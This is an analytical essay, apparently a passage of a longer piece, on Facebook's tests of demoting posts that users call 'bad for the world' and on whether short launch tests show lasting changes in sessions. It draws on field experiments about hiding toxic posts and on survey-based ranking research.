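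Hao defines engagement more broadly, as people's tendency to use the platform in any way, and counts L6/7 as a measure of it. On that definition, a fall in sessions is a fall in engagement. But the definition covers both angry comments and return visits, and the difference between them matters for judging Facebook. People may regret an angry comment, while a company that protects return visits can at least argue that people come back because they get something from the feed.

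That argument has limits, because people also open apps out of habit or because their phone buzzes. According to Hao, Facebook's teams had experimented with the content and frequency of notifications to raise L6/7. A visit prompted by a notification is weak evidence that the person valued their previous visit.

Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement partly because engagement brings people back, so the first version may have reduced sessions by removing posts that people enjoyed arguing about. The Times did not report what happened to comments, likes or shares in either test, so this explanation cannot be checked.

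An earlier decision suggests that Facebook cared more about return visits than about time spent. Meta told the Senate that its 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions" reduced time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and that it regarded the change as a success. Hagey and Horwitz report that the same change mostly improved the number of daily users, so the decision is consistent with a limit on how many visits Facebook was willing to lose.

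### Two decisions about comments and shares

In the spring of 2020, Facebook faced a similar choice over "downstream MSI". This part of the ranking score moved a post higher if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing its effect on civic and health posts helped slow the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other kinds of posts. One reason was that the classifier for civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence.

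In an April 2020 memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could "go broad". Stepanov added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is one manager's account of a meeting, written for colleagues, but it is the clearest public statement of a launch limit at Facebook. The word "material" again suggests some tolerance for small losses in MSI.

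The limit in this case was on MSI, a count of comments, reactions and shares, so "values lost to engagement" is a fairer description of this decision than of the "bad for the world" one. The limit also made the proposal almost impossible to launch, because the proposal was meant to stop rewarding posts for the comments and shares they would attract, and such a change usually reduces both.

Facebook changed its approach to political posts in 2021. On 27 January, three weeks after the attack on the Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that the company wanted to reduce political content in the News Feed and "turn down the temperature", according to SiliconANGLE's *Mark Zuckerberg says Facebook will cut back on News Feed political content* (2021). In August Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. It eventually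 stopped using these predictions to raise political posts in the feed.

Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. His explanation sounds more like a trade-off than a limit, because it allows engagement to fall if the gain is large enough.

Since Stepanov's proposal, users had told Facebook in surveys that they wanted less politics, and critics had attacked the company because people had used its site to organise the protests that led to the riot. The loss of sessions was probably smaller too, because the change covered only politics. Raychoudhury put political content at 6 per cent of what people saw at the height of the 2020 election campaign. If political posts were about as important as other posts in bringing people back, removing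 these predictions for politics would lose about one-seventeenth as many sessions as removing them for everything. Political posts may well have been more important than that, in which case the loss would be larger.

Facebook was therefore unwilling in 2020 to accept a material loss of MSI across the whole feed, but in 2021 it accepted less engagement on political posts. The "bad for the world" demotion applied to posts on any subject, so Facebook could not contain the loss by limiting the demotion to one topic. Instead, the team made each demotion weaker.

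### Whether the demotion still exists

Facebook first published a list of the kinds of content it demotes in September 2021, ten months after the Times article. The company said its choices were based partly on feedback from users, according to The Star's *Facebook explains content it demotes in news feed in bid for transparency* (2021). The change log for Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, which runs from December 2021 to July 2025, lists no "bad for the world" signal among the items added, revised or removed.

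Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content*, updated in April 2025, gives examples of what the company demotes in response to surveys and other feedback. All of them are much narrower than "bad for the world": clickbait, posts that beg for likes and comments, links to slow, broken or ad-covered websites, and comments that people repeatedly copy and paste.

Facebook may have dropped the demotion before it published the first list, or kept it in a form the list doesn't cover. Meta says the guidelines describe content it reduces "for everyone", and that it separately uses personalised ranking to make some posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. If the 2020 model predicted each viewer's own answer, Meta could treat it as personalised ranking and leave it off the list.

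The log does show that in March 2023 Meta removed what looks like a related signal, "Posts from Broadly Untrusted News Publishers", because it no longer used it for ranking. The name suggests a link to Facebook's earlier polls about which news sources users trusted, although the entry does not mention surveys.

Meta has since shortened the list considerably. In October 2023 it removed the guideline on borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking the rules, and said it now handled them through personalised ranking. In July 2025 it removed fourteen more guidelines, including those for suspiciously viral posts, sensationalist health content and posts by people who repeatedly broke its rules. Meta gave a reason for removing only one of the fourteen, the guideline on comments that users were likely to report or hide, saying it had moved the handling of those comments to personalised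 ranking too. It may have ended the other thirteen demotions or reorganised them.

These removals followed a wider policy change. On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and stop demoting posts there for being rated false by fact-checkers. It also said that it had been demoting too many posts merely because its systems predicted they might break the rules, and that it would end most of those demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. Requiring greater confidence means that fewer acceptable posts are demoted but more harmful ones are left in place. This is nearly the reverse of the second "bad for the world" experiment, which demoted more posts but each by less.

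The announcement dealt with predicted rule-breaking, so it would not necessarily have ended a demotion based on predicted survey answers. It also did not apply everywhere at once. In its report to the EU on the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still evaluating how far the new practices should apply to its products.

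## Would the loss of sessions have lasted?

Launch tests usually last one or two weeks. If the test of the first "bad for the world" model did too, the fall in sessions reflects people's reactions in the first fortnight, so it doesn't show whether they would still have been opening Facebook less often a year later. An early loss can turn into a gain, as it did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, or keep growing, as it did when Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed.

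### Why two weeks can give the wrong answer

Someone who has opened Facebook at breakfast for eight years will probably keep doing so for a while after the feed changes, whether it gets better or worse. People need many visits to notice that a feed has become more worth opening, and longer to form a new habit. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on online experiments, describes how a test can overstate or understate a lasting effect. Under a novelty effect, people respond strongly to a change and then lose interest. Under a primacy effect, their response grows as they get used to it. The paper also describes a choice much like Facebook's, in which a test shows a gain in one important measure and a loss in another. If the lasting effects differ from those in the test, the company can make the wrong decision.

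A simple formula shows how much may depend on what people learn:

$$\Delta(t) = d + \ell\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$$

Here Δ(*t*) is the percentage change in sessions *t* days after the feed changes, *d* is the immediate effect, *ℓ* is the further effect once people have fully adjusted, and *τ* sets how slowly they adjust. Suppose the immediate effect is a loss of 0.10 per cent and *τ* is 60 days, and consider two cases. People come to like the new feed in the first (*ℓ* = +0.15) and gradually lose interest in it in the second (*ℓ* = −0.15).

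| Day | People come to like it | People lose interest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | −0.07% | −0.13% |
| 90 | +0.02% | −0.22% |
| 365 | +0.05% | −0.25% |

On day 14, both feeds have fewer sessions than the old feed, and a test accurate to within 0.05 percentage points could barely detect the difference between them. A year later, one has more sessions than the old feed and the other has 0.25% fewer.

Some measures even move the wrong way at first. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016) gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People need more attempts to find what they want, so they search more, and the company's share of searches rises for a while. A worse feed might likewise raise sessions temporarily, if people who don't find news of their friends the first time keep checking back for it.

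The people who write posts also adapt, but hardly at all during a test. If a demotion cuts a page's views by 20 per cent among 1 per cent of users, the page loses 0.2 per cent of its total views, and its owners have no reason to change anything. After a full launch, the page would lose 20 per cent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* argues that platforms often give political actors an incentive to be more divisive, so reducing that incentive could change what they post. Sessions might then recover if these actors posted something better, or fall further if they posted less.

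A test that assigns users one by one also leaves out most effects on their friends. Suppose a demotion leads people to write 2 per cent fewer comments. In a small test, nearly all of a test user's friends still have the old feed and comment as much as before, so the user receives about as many replies. After a launch, everyone would receive 2 per cent fewer replies and have less reason to come back, so the test would have understated the loss of sessions.

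Changes in how friends behave can also reduce the loss of sessions. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found that hiding toxic posts from people made their own posts and comments on Facebook 30 per cent less toxic on average. If the demotion applied to everyone, people would see fewer hostile posts and fewer hostile comments from friends, and some might find Facebook more pleasant to visit.

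### What fewer sessions could mean

Even a lasting fall in sessions would not show that people had lost anything they cared about. They might have stopped checking the app compulsively, or found less in it that they valued, or received fewer replies and notifications. Each explanation predicts that different visits would disappear:

| Explanation | Visits that disappear | How people rate the visits they still make |
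|---|---|---|
| Less compulsive checking | Very short ones in which people do little | The same or better |
| Less valued content | Longer ones that people started themselves | Worse |
| Fewer replies | Ones that started with a notification | About the same |

Facebook could probably have found the length and starting point of each visit in its own logs, but it would have needed a survey to get the ratings. Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app, although this misses anyone who doesn't come back.

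General questions about satisfaction are less useful, because ranking changes seldom affect the answers enough to measure. The switch to meaningful social interactions was one of the largest changes Facebook had made to the feed, yet in a 2018 test it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal document from 2020 that describes such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

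Google's search-ads team has a method that could separate the effects of changed habits from those of changed content. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2015) describes how the team measures whether people have learned to ignore or notice ads by comparing groups once both receive the same treatment. The team thought this could also help with studying long-term changes in how often people visit a website. Facebook could have run the demotion for three months and then given both groups the old feed. If the test group had made 0.10 per cent fewer visits during the demotion and still made 0.04 per cent fewer just afterwards, the 0.04 would reflect new habits or expectations, and the other 0.06 would reflect the change in content.

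*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another). They also continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended, which is evidence that some Facebook use is habitual. This suggests that a company can lose many sessions without making its users worse off. But the experiment tested giving up Facebook altogether, which is very different from using it with some posts moved down.

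The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating people's deliberate choices, made through settings and controls, as the best evidence of what they value over time. If a platform lacks such data, the institute suggests looking at which accounts people follow. Facebook could have checked whether users in the test unfollowed more or fewer friends and pages. But few people use controls, so this evidence would have come from a minority.

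### Early losses that reversed

The closest long-run evidence from Facebook comes from the opposite kind of experiment, in which the company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. These are the parts of the ranking formula that raise good posts or lower poor ones. Staff called this group the "minimal integrity holdout". After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with views up about 0.4 per cent, but after two years they were less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a 2019 internal document and the second from Jeff Horwitz's *Broken Code*.

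The experiment implies that including the quality terms reduced activity on Facebook at first, but later increased it by more than the initial loss. If a team had proposed the terms based on a two-week test, under a rule against any loss of activity, it would probably have had to withdraw them.

The published account gives no figure for the loss after two years and does not show when the gain disappeared. It covers views and overall activity, not sessions specifically. Facebook also removed several terms at once, and the terms against clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements, had the biggest impact. People probably tire of these because they click on the first few headlines that promise a shocking secret, then learn to ignore them.

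YouTube had a similar experience when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. The figures come from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, as quoted in a book by the investor John Doerr, and they don't include the size of the gain. Viewers may also learn faster on YouTube than on Facebook, since a bad video can waste ten minutes and a bad post only a few seconds.

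Facebook later saw the same reversal in visits themselves, after a change to notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the company's data scientists on an experiment in which they sent one group only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Visits fell at first, but the team suspected that satisfied users would eventually come more often, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended higher than they would have been with the usual number of notifications. The experiment changed notifications rather than the content of the feed, but it shows that an early fall in visits can be temporary even on a site whose users have had years to form habits.

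These cases probably overstate how often losses reverse. People writing business books or company blogs have little reason to describe a demotion that lowered watch time by 0.5 per cent and kept it lower. Many such changes would also have failed their launch tests, so nobody would have measured them for long enough to see whether the loss lasted.

### Losses that kept growing

Tests of chronological feeds are less encouraging. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed. After 10 days their time on the site had fallen by 3 per cent, and it was still falling when the experiment ended. In a 2020 experiment, users given a similar feed spent on average 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they viewed about 38 per cent fewer posts per day than other users, according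 to a 2022 paper.

A chronological feed is a far bigger change than a demotion, since it discards nearly all of the ranking. The three experiments also used different feeds, so their results can't be combined into one curve. But several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that their own long-running tests still showed losses in time spent and retention after months or years, so people don't always come to prefer a feed that offers them less of what they react to.

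Sessions could have followed either pattern after the "bad for the world" demotion. If the demoted posts mostly disappointed people, sessions would probably have recovered, as activity did with the quality terms. If people kept coming back for those posts, sessions might have stayed lower.

### Posts that repel people and posts that keep them

In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content from sensitive content. Low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam, scams and misinformation, draws engagement but gives people a poor experience, so platforms can increase retention by demoting it. Sensitive content (nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech) also draws engagement, but it typically attracts people to a platform, so removing it would tend to reduce retention in both the short and long run.

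The phrase "bad for the world" covers both low-quality and sensitive posts. Respondents to the Neely Center's survey mentioned misleading posts, which are mostly low quality, about as often as posts that stir up hate, fear or anger, which are mostly sensitive. The Facebook model may have identified low-quality posts more than sensitive ones, if staff did choose the question because its answers matched their measures of misinformation.

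The same loss of sessions in a two-week test could later become a gain or remain a loss, depending on how much of it came from demoting low-quality posts and how much from demoting hostile ones. Suppose sessions fall by 0.10 per cent in the test, with 0.06 from demoting low-quality posts and 0.04 from demoting hostile posts. If the low-quality part turns into a gain of 0.05 over two years and the hostile part doesn't change, sessions end up 0.01 per cent higher than before the demotions. If hostile posts instead account for 0.08 of the original loss, and the remaining 0.02 turns into a gain of 0.02, sessions end up 0.06 per cent lower.

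Facebook could have tested whether the loss would last by demoting the two kinds of post for separate groups of users and waiting at least six months. Cunningham writes that platform leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in retention, so Facebook had some reason to wait and see whether a short-run loss would reverse.

Cunningham's claim about sensitive content is based on industry experience, and the published summary gives no figures for it. It also conflicts with Raychoudhury's argument on Facebook's research site that extremist posts drive users away. Both could be partly right. A slur aimed at a user's own group may drive that user off the site, while an insult aimed at the other party may keep the user reading, and an average over all users would not show these separate effects.

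### Field experiments on hostile posts

Outside researchers have since tested what happens when people see fewer hostile posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After recording what people did for two weeks, the extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them, chosen at random, for six weeks. Text counted as toxic if a model predicted that at least three in ten raters would call it that. This removed 7 per cent of the posts, comments and replies that this group would have seen.

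People in the treated group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9.2 per cent less) and saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. So they had not lost interest in social media in general. Facebook loses as much when a visit moves to a competitor as when it disappears, but the shift is poor evidence that people were breaking a compulsive habit.

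In a separate survey experiment, the same researchers showed posts to 4,120 people and found that those who saw more toxic ones were 18 per cent more likely to click through to the comments. They then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. People seemed to want more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which would mean they were drawn to something they'd rather avoid. Swearing made no clear difference to the amount. These results support the idea that some of the visits Facebook lost in 2020 were not worth much to the people who would have made them.

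A later experiment by an overlapping team suggests the opposite. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and analysed 664 people. They did not study the effect on use, because they had not recorded people's behaviour beforehand. They refer readers to the 2025 paper for that. They measured anxiety and depression instead, and both got worse. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect.

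The researchers attribute the effect on symptoms mainly to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics. Someone who reads a cousin's rude post still learns what the cousin is angry about. If demoting "bad for the world" posts had a similar effect, some of the lost sessions would have been visits that kept people in touch.

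The finding should be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. The main analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though the researchers found no sign that the treatment affected who dropped out. The extension also removed toxic posts completely, while demotion leaves many of them visible further down the feed.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is the longest of these experiments and the most relevant to whether a loss lasts. It assigned 9,386 desktop users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which ran for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the rankings promoted or added constructive posts or news, and one also demoted toxic posts. Taking all five together, the researchers found these effects:

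| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes per day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes per day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes per day |
| Index of positive experiences on social media | −0.038 standard deviations |

Hostility fell by the equivalent of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. Facebook lost about 22 seconds a day per person and X gained about 19.

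The researchers think the effects are lasting, because earlier industry research suggests that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. That fits the YouTube case but fits Facebook's notification test less well, since visits there took much longer to recover. A single average for each platform also doesn't show whether the loss on Facebook was shrinking or growing towards the end.

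The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, or give people who write posts a reason to change what they write. The researchers expect that both limits made hostility fall less than it would if a platform adopted the rankings. This experiment can't show how a full launch would affect use, but the results from Facebook suggest that a small loss of use could last longer than a two-week test.

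### Asking people whether they will come back

A platform can avoid much of the conflict by asking users a different question. Bakhshi and colleagues developed "Retentive Relevance", a question about returning for more posts like the last one. They designed it to predict return visits, then tested whether it did.

They started with a model that predicted whether someone would come back to watch videos the next day. It already used four weeks of the person's past behaviour, that day's activity and facts about the video. They then added the answer to one survey question at a time:

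| Survey answer added | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| Likely to return for more like this | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 0.838 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Although Facebook had long used the "worth your time" question in ranking, knowing that a person thought a video was worth watching did not help predict whether they would return the next day.

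The team then used its model of the answers to help rank a personalised video feed on a large social media platform, which the paper does not name. Promoted videos got a fixed bonus, while those with a predicted probability *p* below 0.38 lost points according to the formula

$$\text{penalty} = \beta\,(0.38 - p)$$

where β sets the overall strength. A video at 0.30 loses 0.08β and one at 0.08 loses 0.30β, so the demotion is mild for borderline cases and grows steadily for worse ones.

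In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. The true gain could therefore be anything from almost nothing to 0.056 per cent. Complaints fell by much more:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
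| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

Unlike the first "bad for the world" model, this one increased sessions while reducing the material people complained about. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that a platform can improve users' experience, its own growth and the quality of its content at the same time. They acknowledge that results from 14 days and next-day visits do not establish an effect on longer-run value. The two-week gain is therefore as uncertain a guide to the long run as a two-week loss would be.

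People know more about their own plans than about a post's effects on strangers, so their answers to the question are probably better informed. A demotion built on those answers is also likely to pass a launch test based on sessions, so staff have less reason to weaken it.

But nobody who answers it has been asked about anyone else. The two questions would lead a platform to treat some posts differently, such as the doctored clip of a politician that a viewer enjoys but disapproves of:

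| Post | Would the viewer return for more? | Would the viewer call it bad for the world? | Ranking by return visits | Ranking by "bad for the world" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait about a celebrity | No | Yes | Down | Down |
| Doctored clip that the viewer enjoys | Yes | Yes | Up | Down |
| Notice about polling hours | No | No | Down | No change |
| Friend's holiday photo | Yes | No | Up | No change |

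The clip and the notice are the downside of the change. If Cunningham is right that partisan and hateful posts tend to bring people back to Facebook, there would be many posts like the clip.

The fall in complaints does not rule this out. People report a video or mark it "not interested" when they dislike seeing it, so complaints should fall whenever a platform gets better at guessing what people like. Someone who enjoys a hateful video won't report it. The team also tracked measures based on Meta's quality and integrity classifiers, which could have detected such videos, but the published list of significant changes includes none of these measures.

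Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention but others were not, depending on the question's wording and how the platform defined retention. As with the "good for the world" question, a company could pick the wording that suited it. But if it picks a question because the answers predict return visits, it can't use that question to check whether return visits are a good goal.

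A platform could use both questions and demote only the posts that people call bad for the world and would not return for. It would lose few sessions and demote much of the clickbait, but not the doctored clip.
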